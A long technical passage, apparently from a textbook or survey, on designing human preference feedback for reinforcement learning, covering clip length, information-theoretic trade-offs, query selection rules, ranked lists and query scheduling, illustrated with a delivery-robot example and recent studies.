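Since published results can't say which length suits a new task, the designer should test several on actual raters. For the delivery robot, suppose that one move takes half a second and that the candidate lengths are 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. A pilot could run as follows:

1. Train the raters first. Let them steer the robot, watch some complete episodes and study a few worked examples. Lyu and colleagues found that people got faster with practice, which would otherwise distort the timings.
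2. Choose 200 pairs of moments from rollouts at different stages of training. Cut clips of all five lengths around each moment, so that every length is tested on the same behaviour.
3. Divide 15 raters into five groups of three. Everyone judges each pair once, but each group sees it at a different length, so nobody judges a short clip from memory of a longer one. Each rater sees 40 pairs at each length, in mixed order.
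4. Play both clips to the end before accepting an answer, and offer "tie" and "can't tell" as separate options. A forced choice would hide the raters' confusion.
5. For each length, record the median time per answer, the share of "can't tell" answers and how often two raters who picked a clip picked the same one.
6. Choose the shortest length at which agreement levels off, provided that "can't tell" answers have levelled off too.

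The numbers in this table are invented to show how the results might look. To keep the example simple, nobody answers "tie".

| Clip length | Median time per answer | "Can't tell" | Agreement between two raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 30% | 60% |
| 1 second | 3.1 seconds | 18% | 70% |
| 2 seconds | 4.1 seconds | 9% | 79% |
| 4 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 4% | 86% |
| 8 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 4% | 87% |

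From 1 second upwards, each extra second of clip adds one second of judging time, so the 2017 rule would give 1-second clips. But agreement keeps rising until 4 seconds, so this procedure gives 4-second clips. With 200 pairs and three raters per pair, each agreement figure has a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points. The rise from 79% to 86% is therefore probably real, but the difference between 86% and 87% could easily be chance. With only 100 pairs, even the rise from 79% to 86% would be doubtful.

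The agreement figures also give a rough idea of how often raters are wrong. Suppose each rater independently picks the better clip with probability $p$, which is above one half. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is $A=p^2+(1-p)^2$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

Agreement of 70% means about 18% of choices are wrong, and agreement of 86% means about 8% are. One hour of judging would produce about 950 usable answers from 1-second clips, at the 18% error rate, or about 570 from 4-second clips, at the 8% rate.

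The larger number of answers might make up for random slips, but not for a mistake that many raters share. With 1-second clips, for example, raters might mark down every sidestep because they never see the robot get round the flower bed. Longer clips may also add less time than the timings suggest. In *RIME* (2024), where raters worked while the agent was training, labelling for a one-legged robot took about 5 of the roughly 20 minutes they had to commit. Doubling the judging time would add only about a quarter to that total.

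The share of "can't tell" answers should be considered together with agreement, because dropping the difficult pairs makes the remaining answers look better. In *DAPPER* (2025), people called around 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, but they were right more than 80% of the time when they chose. Similar behaviour can therefore make a pair hard to judge at any clip length, which is another reason to use the same pairs at every length.

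*R2S-Eval* (2026) provides a rough benchmark. Three people compared 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings, and were unanimous on 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80.0% in the other. With two options, a split vote still leaves one of the three pairs of raters in agreement, so the average agreement between two raters was about 86% and 87%. If agreement in the pilot levels off far below this, the instructions may be unclear or the raters may want different things, and longer clips are unlikely to help.

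Three raters per pair are enough to compare average agreement across clip lengths, but may be too few to determine which clip in a particular pair is better. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that rating text and audio responses with moderate reliability required 3 to 4 raters per item. With about nine raters, reliability was good for audio and nearly good for text.

Raters can agree closely and still share a mistake, so the designer should also ask a few experienced people to judge about 50 of the pairs with several extra seconds of video before and after each clip. If the majority answers for 4-second clips often differ from theirs, the clips are still too short. A smaller version of the pilot is also worth repeating later in training. Early on, one robot may drive straight into the flower bed while the other doesn't, and a second of video is enough to show this. Once both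 robots reliably avoid the flowers, raters may need to see a whole detour to tell which one took the better route.

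## Clip length and what each comparison teaches

Longer clips can make raters' answers more accurate but less informative. Suppose the delivery robot earns 0.1 more reward per step under one policy than under another. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, they choose the better policy's clip 73% of the time when clips last 10 steps, and 99.3% of the time when clips last 50. If it is already known which policy is better, the answers to nearly all 50-step queries are predictable and teach the reward model little, a problem called *saturation*.

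The reward model still has to learn how much better the policy is. If it only ranks paving above flower bed, a robot can't work out how long a detour is worth taking. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a reward gap can be estimated from how often raters choose the worse clip. They do so in about one in four answers with 10-step clips, but only about one in 150 with 50-step clips.

### How much one answer says about the gap

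Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown number. Here the unknown is the gap per step, $g$. For clips of $L$ steps, the probability that the better clip wins and the information in one comparison are

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-gL}},\qquad I=L^2\,p(1-p)$$

The factor $L^2$ favours long clips, because a small change in $g$ changes the difference between the two totals by $L$ times as much. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the answer is a coin flip and shrinks towards zero as it becomes certain. A rater watches two clips, so dividing $I$ by $2L$ gives the information per step watched. For a gap of 0.1:

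| Clip length in steps | Better clip wins | Information per comparison | Information per step watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 62% | 5.9 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 73% | 19.7 | 0.98 |
| 15 | 82% | 33.6 | 1.12 |
| 24 | 92% | 43.9 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 16.6 | 0.17 |

Information per comparison peaks when clips are about 24 steps long, and information per step peaks at about 15. After $n$ comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{nI}$, where $I$ is the information per comparison. With 1,000 comparisons, that is 0.005 for 24-step clips, 0.008 for 50-step clips and 0.063 for single steps. With 100 comparisons of 50-step clips, there is about an even chance that the better clip wins every time, and then the data put no upper limit on the gap.

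For other gaps, the peaks fall where $gL$ is about 2.4 and 1.54. The best clip length is therefore about 5 or 3 steps when the gap is 0.5 per step, and about 120 or 77 steps when the gap is 0.02. As the agent improves, the differences between its rollouts shrink, so the useful clip length grows.

If the designer only wants to know which policy is better, saturation does no harm. One comparison of 50-step clips gives the right answer 99.3% of the time. Five comparisons of 10-step clips use the same amount of footage, but a majority vote among them is right only 88% of the time.

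The calculation assumes that the gap is the same at every step and that length affects answers only through the totals, but either assumption may not hold. If the only difference between two policies is one trampled flower, a longer clip is more likely to include it but doesn't make it count for more. If raters judge average quality instead of the total, their answers may not become more certain as clips get longer.

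Random answers make long clips less informative. If raters answer at random 10% of the time, as the 2017 system assumed, the clip length that gives the most information per comparison falls from 24 steps to about 20, and the information in a 50-step comparison falls from 16.6 to 1.7. This is because a vote for the worse clip, which would otherwise be good evidence that the reward gap is small, is now probably a random answer.

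### Bounds that grow exponentially with length

Saturation also appears in mathematical results on how fast an agent can learn. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) studies a closely related problem in which a rater gives each segment a thumbs up or down instead of comparing two. The probability of a thumbs up is a logistic function of the segment's total reward. The agent plays a set number of episodes, each divided into equal segments, and gets a rating for every segment.

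They proved an upper limit on how much reward their algorithm loses while it learns, compared with acting optimally throughout. The limit contains the factor

$$e^{L\,r_{\max}/2}$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward a step can earn. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If $r_{\max}$ is 0.5, the factor is 1.3 for single steps, 12 for 10-step segments and about 70 billion for 100-step segments.

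The worst case is a task in which the best action leads to a state that gives a reward of $r_{\max}$ at every step, while all other actions lead to a state that gives slightly less. Over 100 steps, the totals might be 50 and 49.5. Both would almost certainly get a thumbs up, so the agent can't learn from the answers which action was better.

Shorter segments also bring more answers per episode, but this alone doesn't explain the benefit. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for a rater who reports each segment's total reward as a noisy number. Here shorter segments hardly help, even though they bring just as many extra answers, because each answer covers fewer steps and this cancels the advantage of having more answers. Length therefore matters so much in the thumbs-up case because yes-or-no answers saturate. Simulations on small artificial tasks with 100-step episodes agreed with both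 results.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extended this work to tasks with too many states to list, where the algorithm describes each state and action by a set of known features. They found the same exponential factor for thumbs-up answers, and again almost no effect of length for numerical ones. They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode. Equal segments gave the best guarantee, but the guarantee is only an upper limit on the loss, so other cuts might still do better. The comparison also leaves out how people judge segments, and they may find it easier to judge a complete manoeuvre than half of one.

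These results apply only partly to comparisons. A large total saturates thumbs-up answers, but it doesn't saturate a comparison unless the other segment's total is very different. If the totals are 50 and 49.5, the difference is 0.5, and a Bradley–Terry rater picks the better segment 62% of the time, which is informative. A worst-case guarantee for comparisons still has to cover the most unequal pair possible, here 50 against −50, so its constant can also grow exponentially with length. Pairs of rollouts from similar policies have totals much closer together than that.

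The bounds also can't be used to predict how many answers a project needs. For 100-step segments in a task with 9 states and 5 actions, the size Du and colleagues simulated, the proof that no algorithm can do better applies only after more than $10^{21}$ episodes. The narrower practical lesson is that long clips are wasteful when one clip is obviously better than the other.

### Raters who look ahead

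All of this assumes that raters judge only what happens in the clip. A rater who sees the robot approaching the door may also give it credit for the delivery that will probably follow. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, built a learning method around this idea. In their model, a rater compares two segments by the quantity

$$G=\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L)$$

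The first part is the discounted reward from every step except the last. The second is the rater's forecast, $\hat Q$, of the reward from the last step onwards if the robot keeps following the same policy. The forecast may be wrong by up to $\nu$ in either direction. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to the two values of $G$.

SP3O has no reward model. Each round works as follows:

1. Run the current policy and cut the rollouts into segments of $L$ steps that don't overlap.
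2. Pair segments at random and put each pair to several raters.
3. Turn the share of votes, $q$, into an estimated difference, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A 73% vote, for example, gives a difference of 1.
4. Make the actions in the better segment more likely, in proportion to the estimated difference, with a limit on how much each update can change the policy.

Assmus and colleagues proved that if the forecasts are exact and the segments come from the current policy, these segments update the policy in the same direction as complete runs would. Saturation is still a problem because a unanimous vote gives an infinite estimate in step 3.

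They also derived a bound that shows how length affects the error. Suppose the raters' pairs contain $N$ steps in total and each step earns between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in estimating the policy's value from the segments is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma}\;+\;\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The first term is sampling error, which grows with $L$ because the same footage yields fewer segments when each is longer. The second term comes from the raters' forecasts and shrinks with $L$ because a forecast at the end of a longer segment concerns a more distant future, which the discount factor weights less.

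If $\gamma=0.95$, $N=10{,}000$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\nu=10$, the most reward a policy can earn is 20, so forecasts may be off by half the range.

| Segment length | Sampling error | Forecast error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 10.00 | 10.38 |
| 20 | 1.72 | 3.77 | 5.49 |
| 40 | 2.43 | 1.35 | 3.78 |
| 60 | 2.98 | 0.48 | 3.46 |
| 100 | 3.84 | 0.06 | 3.90 |

The best length is 60 steps, but any length from about 45 to 80 keeps the bound within 5% of its minimum. With four times as much footage, the best length rises to 76 steps and the bound falls to 1.89. The best length rises because more footage reduces only the sampling error, which leaves room for longer segments.

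The answer depends heavily on $\nu$, which nobody has measured for real raters. If forecasts were never off by more than 2, the bound would be lowest for segments of a single step, because raters who forecast that well would have little need to watch what happens next.

The best length of 60 doesn't contradict the earlier figures of 15 and 24, because those figures depend on how raters compare segments, which the bound leaves out. It assumes the algorithm can observe each segment's perceived value $G$ as a number, but raters only say which of two segments they prefer. Including the noise and saturation in their answers would probably favour shorter segments.

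### Testing the trade-off on simulated robots

Assmus and colleagues tested the trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with episodes of 1,000 steps. They tried every clip length from 5 to 40 steps in increments of 5, at six budgets from one sixteenth to twice the footage in their main experiment, and averaged each result over 4,000 training runs. The best length grew with the budget, as the bound predicts.

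This supports the direction of the prediction more than it supports the formula. The rater was a program that had access to the true reward. Its forecast was the reward the robot earned in the rest of the rollout, which no human rater could see. Errors in such a forecast are mostly random and tend to average out over many segments, whereas the bound allows for errors that never average out.

The experiment also used far more answers than people could give. The main budget was 90,000 steps per update, equal to 45 pairs of complete runs or 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments. The program answered each pair 50 times, and training took 100 updates, so training on segments used about 11 million answers. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human answers for each robot task. Assmus and colleagues accept that their method suits only tasks where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using rules or AI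 raters to provide it.

In their main experiment, they compared SP3O at lengths of 5, 20 and 50 with three methods that learn directly from comparisons of whole runs: Online DPO, P3O and ZPG. They varied the horizon and measured the average reward per step:

| Robot | SP3O as the horizon grew | Other methods as the horizon grew |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | Improved | Online DPO improved, P3O stayed level, ZPG got worse |
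| HalfCheetah | Stayed level | P3O stayed level, Online DPO and ZPG got worse |
| Swimmer | Improved | All three got worse |

At the longest horizon, SP3O beat the other methods on every robot with at least one of its three clip lengths. Choosing the best of the three afterwards gives it some advantage, and so does the number of answers. All methods except ZPG got the same amount of footage, but a longer horizon gives SP3O more pairs, while the number of whole-run pairs stays the same.

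The simulated rater judged whole runs by their average reward per step, so its answers did not become more certain just because the runs were longer. Saturation therefore can't explain why the other methods got worse. The answers may instead have become less certain, and so less informative, because long runs of the same policy tend to have similar averages. If so, whole-run comparisons can fail in more than one way.

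### Fixed queries or fixed footage

Results on clip length seem to disagree partly because researchers hold different things constant. Some fix the number of queries, so longer clips give the learner more footage with no apparent drawback. Others fix the total footage, which shorter clips divide into more queries, so the learner gets more answers.

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) used *LEMUR*, a method for learning from several raters with conflicting goals, to train a simulated runner for two programmed raters, one of which preferred speed and the other low effort. Each rater answered 300 queries, whether the segments were 1, 35 or 50 steps long. Runners trained on shorter segments learned faster at first but levelled off after about 200,000 steps of practice, while those trained on 50-step segments overtook them and kept improving.

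In Adikari and colleagues' experiment, longer segments also gave the reward model more footage, since 300 pairs of 50-step segments contain 30,000 steps and 300 pairs of single steps contain 600. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from added context, as they suggest, and how much came from fifty times as much footage. It also can't show where the benefit would end, because it used five runs per length and no segments longer than 50 steps.

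| Simulated test | What stayed fixed | Lengths in steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 700 queries | Single frames against clips of 15 to 60 | Clips did much better |
| Adikari and colleagues | 300 queries per rater | 1, 35, 50 | 50 did best in the end |
| Assmus and colleagues | Total steps in the pairs | 5 to 40 | The best length rose with the budget |
| Du and colleagues, thumbs up or down | Episodes, with every step rated | 1 to 100 | Shorter was better |

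In the information calculation's example with a gap of 0.1, lengthening the clips within the range of 15 to 24 steps makes each comparison more informative but each step less so. Christiano and colleagues likewise reported that longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame.

Human raters are limited by time, and even the shortest query takes a few seconds, so the best clip length for a given number of hours lies between the two peaks. With the invented timings from the pilot study above, the best length would be about 17 moves for a gap of 0.1.

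Knox and colleagues used three-step segments in most of their experiments. They expected longer segments to make it harder to tell which step earned a preference, but also to show more varied combinations of events. The information calculation leaves out both effects because it has only one unknown number to estimate, whereas a real reward model has to score many kinds of step at once.

### What cutting can hide

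Some tasks can't be learned from short clips, no matter how many clips raters judge. Nidadala and Guthi (2026) proved this in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* for agents that learn only from fixed recordings divided into windows of a set length.

Their simplest example can be adapted to the delivery robot. At the gate, the robot takes one of two boxes that look the same, only one of which contains the parcel. It then walks to the door along a path that leaves it no choices. On the last step somebody opens the box, and the robot earns 1 if the parcel is inside and 0 if not. If the walk takes $L$ steps, the episode has $L+2$. If the learner sees only the $L$ steps of the walk, every window looks the same whichever box the robot took, so even unlimited data can't show which box to choose.

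According to Nidadala and Guthi, cutting episodes into windows is safe only if two policies of different value never produce the same collection of windows. In a second example, the windows differ but leave out a large penalty. A greedy action earns 1 at each step and leads to the penalty after the window ends, so a learner that maximises reward within the window always chooses the greedy action.

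The proof applies less directly to the usual preference method, because only the reward model learns from clips. The policy still trains on whole episodes, and its value estimates can connect the choice at the gate with a reward at the door. This works if and only if some clips show the box being opened and the networks' inputs show which box the robot is carrying.

Ending a segment before the outcome is a bigger problem for a method like SP3O, because it trains the policy directly on the segments. Events after a segment ends can affect the policy only through the rater's forecast, and a rater can't forecast different outcomes from two identical walks.

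Knox and colleagues proved that comparisons can fail to identify the best route even when the clips show every part of the task. Suppose the robot can reach the door in one move through the flower bed, which scores −10, or in two moves around it. If each detour move scores −4, the detour totals −8 and is the better route. If each scores −6, the detour totals −12 and the flower bed is better. In both cases, a rater who compares single moves and never makes a mistake prefers a detour move to the flower-bed move, so collecting more of these answers can't determine which route is better.

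How often raters mistakenly choose the worse move helps the reward model learn how much worse it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters would wrongly choose the flower-bed move about 0.25% of the time if detour moves score −4, and 1.8% of the time if they score −6. With unlimited answers, the reward model could distinguish the two cases. But if raters also answer at random 10% of the time, the rates become 5.2% and 6.6%, and the reward model would need roughly 2,000 answers about this one pair of moves to distinguish them reliably.

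The reward model learns which route is better much faster from two-move clips. The rater can compare the whole detour with a clip in which the robot crosses the flower bed and then waits at the door, and will usually prefer the better route. But this works only because the detour fits in the clip. Knox and colleagues show that for any fixed clip length, the same problem can be recreated in a task whose detour is one move longer than the clip.

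## Choosing which clips to compare

Even a small task has far more pairs of segments than anyone could judge. On the 10-by-10 delivery grid that Knox and colleagues used, segments of three moves can form nearly 30 million pairs, and they ended up with 1,812 usable answers. A designer has to decide which rollouts to draw from, where to cut them, which segments to pair and when to ask for comparisons.

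Most of the evidence on these choices comes from simulated raters, so it says little about pairs that people find hard.

### Which rollouts to draw from

At the start of training, the delivery robot moves at random and rarely gets far from the gate, so early clips look much alike. PEBBLE, a 2021 method that several later systems build on, therefore has the agent explore before anyone answers a query. During this phase, the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, which gives raters more varied behaviour to compare.

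Later in training, the stored rollouts include many mistakes that the agent no longer makes. Answers about those mistakes may do little to improve the current policy, a problem known as *query-policy misalignment*. A method called QPA therefore draws its queries from recent experience. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on six simulated robot-arm tasks with a program as the rater, and each ended with an average success rate of 53%. QPA did much better at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) and much worse at closing a window (26% against 60%). QPA also changes how the policy reuses old experience, so the queries may not explain these differences. Old mistakes are still somewhat useful as queries, because the reward model must give them low scores if the policy drifts back towards them.

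Recent rollouts tend to resemble one another, because each policy is a small update of the one before. *DAPPER* avoids this by training a new policy from scratch after every update of the reward model and comparing its rollouts with those of earlier policies. Each new policy takes nearly five million steps of practice and yields 10 queries. That may be acceptable in a fast simulator, but probably not on a physical robot.

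### Where to cut

Cutting clips from rollouts at random is simple, but the clips seldom show rare events. Suppose the delivery robot drops its parcel in one episode out of 50, somewhere near the middle. A 20-move episode contains 17 possible four-move clips, and four of them include the drop. About one random clip in 210 would then show a dropped parcel, or six or seven clips in 700 two-clip queries.

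If dropping the parcel matters, the designer can cut clips around the drops. This requires thinking of drops beforehand and having some way to detect them, such as a weight sensor. Random cuts are still useful for finding behaviour that nobody expected.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by *ensemble disagreement*. The idea is to train several reward models on slightly different data and ask people about the pairs on which their predictions differ most:

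1. Train three reward models. Each learns from its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement, so it misses about 37% of them.
2. Draw about ten times as many candidate pairs as the raters will see.
3. Have each model predict the probability that the left clip wins.
4. Compute the variance of the three predictions for each pair, and send the pairs with the highest variance to the raters.

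Here are four candidates for the delivery robot, with invented predictions:

| Left clip and right clip | Predictions that left wins | Average | Variance | Entropy of the average (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour round the flowers; trampling them | 0.95, 0.96, 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.0001 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Two nearly identical walks on the paving | 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
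| Long detour; short cut across a corner of the bed | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Spinning against a wall; pushing at a bench | 0.05, 0.55, 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

If raters have time for two of these pairs, selecting by disagreement gives them the robot at the wall and the long detour. It leaves out the trampled flowers, where the models all predict the same winner, and the two similar walks, where they all give each clip about a 50% chance of winning.

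A common alternative is to choose the pairs whose average prediction has the highest *entropy*, which means it is closest to 0.5. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark for preference-based methods, includes both this rule and disagreement. The last three pairs in the table have the same entropy, so the two similar walks rank as high as the long detour, although the models would learn little from any answer about the walks.

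*Expected information* does separate them. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

$$I = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}H(p_i),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction of model $i$ and $\bar p$ is the average. The result is high when each model is fairly sure of its answer but the models contradict each other. In this example it gives the same order as variance.

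The expected information calculation can also account for raters who cannot answer. Suppose people click "can't tell" 80% of the time for the robot at the wall and 10% for the long detour, and the system discards those answers. The expected information falls to about 0.08 bits for the robot at the wall and 0.17 for the detour, so the detour becomes the better query.

Even this doesn't account for how useful the information is. An answer about spinning against a wall may change the reward model a great deal without changing the finished policy. Christiano and colleagues wrote that queries should ideally depend on the expected *value* of the information, and called their rule a crude approximation. Computing that value would mean predicting how each possible answer would change the policy, which takes a lot of computation when both the policy and the reward model are neural networks.

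### Why uncertain pairs can be poor queries

In the 2017 ablations, which removed one part of the system at a time, choosing clips by disagreement among the reward models gave worse results on some tasks than choosing them at random. The researchers ran five training runs per robot task and three per Atari game. A program compared the clips, so human confusion cannot explain the worse results.

Reward models probably disagree most where they have the least data. This includes important behaviour that the agent has only just discovered, but also unusual positions that it will never revisit. A rule that selects clips only by disagreement treats both alike. It may also pick many near-copies of the same unusual moment, because it scores each pair independently of the rest of the batch.

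Two clips can look completely different and still be equally bad, like those of the robots at the wall and the bench. Raters then have no basis for choosing between them, and the reward models may disagree about which is worse. If raters guess, each model trains on a different sample of their guesses, so the disagreement can persist and the rule can keep selecting such pairs. Ni and colleagues give the example of clips in which a robot barely moves. These may have high uncertainty, but the reward model learns little about the task from them, and raters can easily mislabel them.

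Recent tests with simulated raters have also had mixed results. Adikari and colleagues compared entropy-based selection with random selection on a simulated runner. The entropy rule, which chose from ten times as many candidates as it needed, stayed slightly ahead over five runs. Longer segments had a much larger effect, although they also meant more footage.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, found a larger benefit on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. Their agent uses learned models of the task to plan actions that look either rewarding or informative. It also has its own rule for choosing queries, which scores each candidate pair by

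$$\text{score}=\text{average}(p_1,\dots,p_n)+\text{standard deviation}(p_1,\dots,p_n)$$

and sends the highest-scoring pairs from the whole store of rollouts to the rater. With the rule switched off, the success rate averaged over training fell from 76.1% to 69.3%. It fell on all ten tasks, but more than a third of the total drop came from a single sweeping task, where success went from 36.4% to 11.2%. The rule also beat both disagreement and entropy on the harder tasks. Entropy did worst at opening a door, where average success was 0.1%.

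In Nabail and colleagues' formula, $p$ is the probability that the left clip beats the right one. The rule therefore differs slightly from their description of it as favouring high predicted reward and high uncertainty. For two excellent clips, $p$ would average about 0.5, as it would for two terrible ones. In the four-pair example, the trampled flowers come first with a score of 0.97, ahead of the robot at the wall with 0.85. If the two flower clips swapped sides, their score would drop to about 0.05.

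The rule therefore selects many pairs for which the models already predict a clear winner. This may be part of why it works. Such a pair usually contains a clip that the reward model rates highly, and if that rating is wrong, the preference label corrects it before the policy learns to imitate the clip. This explanation is untested.

### Pairs that people can tell apart

Two methods from 2025 aim to avoid showing raters pairs they cannot judge. Ni and colleagues choose pairs with visible, contrasting movement. Their program draws random pairs and measures how spread out the gripper's positions are within each segment. It keeps the pairs with the most movement, finds the main axis of the gripper's movement in each segment, and sends raters the pairs whose axes differ most.

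This rule needs no training data, but it assumes that movement matters. It would produce few useful queries for a robot that has to keep a cup steady. An axis also has no forward direction, so the program may not distinguish reaching for a drawer from backing away from it, although a person would.

On the six robot-arm tasks, adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised average success from 53% to 86%. SENIOR also adds a bonus for exploring states that resemble the preferred ones, so this comparison does not show how much the choice of queries contributed. No pair was hard for the simulated rater to judge, so the test could not show whether SENIOR picks pairs that are easier for people to judge, which was the main benefit Ni and colleagues hoped for.

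DAPPER learns which pairs raters can judge. Whenever a rater marks a pair as indistinguishable, a second network, the discriminator, trains on that answer. The discriminator then estimates the probability that raters can judge each new pair, and the system shows raters pairs with a high estimate more often.

The discriminator also affects how the robot behaves. The reward for training each new policy weights the learned human preference at 0.4 and being distinguishable from earlier policies at 0.6. This makes comparisons clearer, but it also rewards the robot for being different even when people don't prefer the difference. A designer who copies this approach should train the final policy on the preference reward alone.

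### Shared starting states

When both clips start from the same state, any difference between them comes from what the agent did afterwards or from chance. If the starting states differ, the rater may favour a robot because it began upright and close to the door. Wilson and colleagues used matched starts, but Christiano and colleagues dropped them because their robots had dozens of moving parts and could never reach most random arrangements of those parts.

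On a physical robot, even returning to a known position takes time. It is faster to search the stored rollouts for segments that start in similar states. For instance, every episode of the delivery task begins at the gate, so clips of the opening moves already start in similar states.

Some queries should compare clips with different start states. If the robot never falls over within a clip that starts upright, pairs matched by start state will never compare standing with lying on the floor. Knox and colleagues deliberately included both matched and unmatched pairs.

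### Ranked lists

Raters can also put several clips in order. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best clip, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For clips with scores $R_1,\dots,R_K$, listed from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{R_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{R_j}}$$

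If three clips score 3, 2 and 1, the best one comes first with probability 0.67. The next best then beats the worst with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has a probability of about 0.49.

Ranking five clips gives up to 6.9 bits of information (about 1.4 per clip watched), since there are 120 possible orders, while choosing between two clips gives at most one bit (half a bit per clip). But sorting five clips can take seven comparisons, and the rater has to remember all five clips while making them.

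Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, tested lists with an AI rater. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that accepts images as well as text, to judge single images from three simulated robot-arm tasks. All images came from the stored rollouts at random. The model answered four queries in each of 182 rounds, and each method had five training runs. These are the average final success rates:

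| Feedback | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Lists of 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Lists of 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Lists of 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Lists of 5, split into pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

A list of five implies ten pairwise comparisons, so the reward model received ten times as many comparisons from lists of five as from pairs, but this did not reliably improve the robots' performance. Lists helped somewhat with the door, but the standard errors for that task were between 13 and 22 percentage points. After correcting for the number of tests, Katkuri and colleagues found that splitting each ranking into pairs made no statistically significant difference.

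They also tried a single list of three clips per round on the drawer task, which took 182 requests instead of the 728 used with pairs. Success averaged 49%, but individual runs ranged from 0% to 85%. When queries are few and chosen at random, results can evidently depend heavily on luck.

These results may not carry over to people watching clips. A still image can show how far a robot has got in opening a drawer, but it shows little about a running robot's gait. People also tire, and Katkuri and colleagues note that raters may struggle to rank a full list when the differences are subtle. For human raters, lists are most promising when the clips are short and clearly different.

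### Why questions must continue during training

The Pong agents that rallied forever learned from 5,000 simulated answers, all collected at the start of training. An untrained player loses most points, so its clips probably contained many examples of missing the ball and few of winning a point. The reward model could learn from these clips that missing is bad, but they gave it much less evidence for judging play once the agent returned every ball. If the queries had continued, raters could have compared an endless rally with a winning shot. The failure did not occur in every run, so a designer who tests a fixed dataset once may miss it.

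Adikari and colleagues found that fresh clips are not always necessary. They kept collecting comparisons during training, but took every clip from 100,000 steps of exploration that the runner had completed beforehand. With simulated raters, the trained runners still reached over 90% of the return of agents that learned from the true rewards. The exploration had rewarded variety, so the stored clips probably included most of the movements that mattered. In Pong, by contrast, early play is less likely to contain the sequence of well-timed moves needed to win a point.

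Asking many questions early gives the policy a usable reward from the start, but some have to wait until there is competent behaviour to judge. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by lowering the query rate gradually. After $T$ steps of training, the rate was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{c}{T+c}$$

with $c$ equal to 2 million for the robot tasks and 5 million for Atari. The rate on Atari therefore halved after 5 million steps and fell to one eleventh by the end of training, at 50 million. If it followed the formula exactly, about 29% of the answers after the initial batch came in the first tenth of training and about 25% in the second half.

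The Atari system began with 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's play and fitted the reward model to them before the agent started learning. This lowered the risk that the agent would settle into bad behavior while the reward model's scores were still meaningless. Later, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones had enough influence. However, it could then lose what it had learned from older ones.

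The 2017 contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate their answers on whatever the agent was doing while they were working. One contractor's departure from the schedule caused irregular progress on the one-legged Hopper. A system can reduce this problem by slowing or pausing the agent when answers fall behind.

UBP2 uses a simpler schedule, requesting 12 to 50 answers every 2,500 steps until the budget runs out. In the door-closing task, a budget of 500 answers is used up in about a tenth of the training period. This worked well on an easy task with a planner that selected for informative behaviour. On a harder task, it would be safer to save some of the budget for the final policy's mistakes.

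### What selection leaves out

Choosing pairs by their content can distort a reward model's scores, because the model will best fit the kinds of pair most common in its training data. This distortion would disappear in the long run if raters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the reward model could represent their preferences, but neither condition holds exactly in practice. Testing only on pairs that an ensemble disagreed on also makes a reward model look worse than it is, while testing only on easy pairs makes it look better. A designer should therefore set aside some randomly chosen pairs for testing, whatever rule selects the rest.

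Leaving out hard pairs also makes it harder to learn how bad one outcome is compared with another. Suppose trampling a flower is as bad as five extra moves. Raters will almost always choose a detour of one extra move over trampling, and trampling over a detour of ten. These answers show only that trampling is worse than one extra move and better than ten. To narrow that range, raters must compare trampling with detours of four, five and six moves, which are the comparisons they find hardest. Without those comparisons, the robot would have to guess how far to walk to avoid a flower.

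Ties are also useful here, because they show that two outcomes are about equally good. Christiano and colleagues noted that ties provide significant information as long as they are not too common. But a "can't tell" answer may mean only that the rater did not understand the clip. Including a few hard pairs in every batch, with separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell", would keep the useful information without tiring raters.

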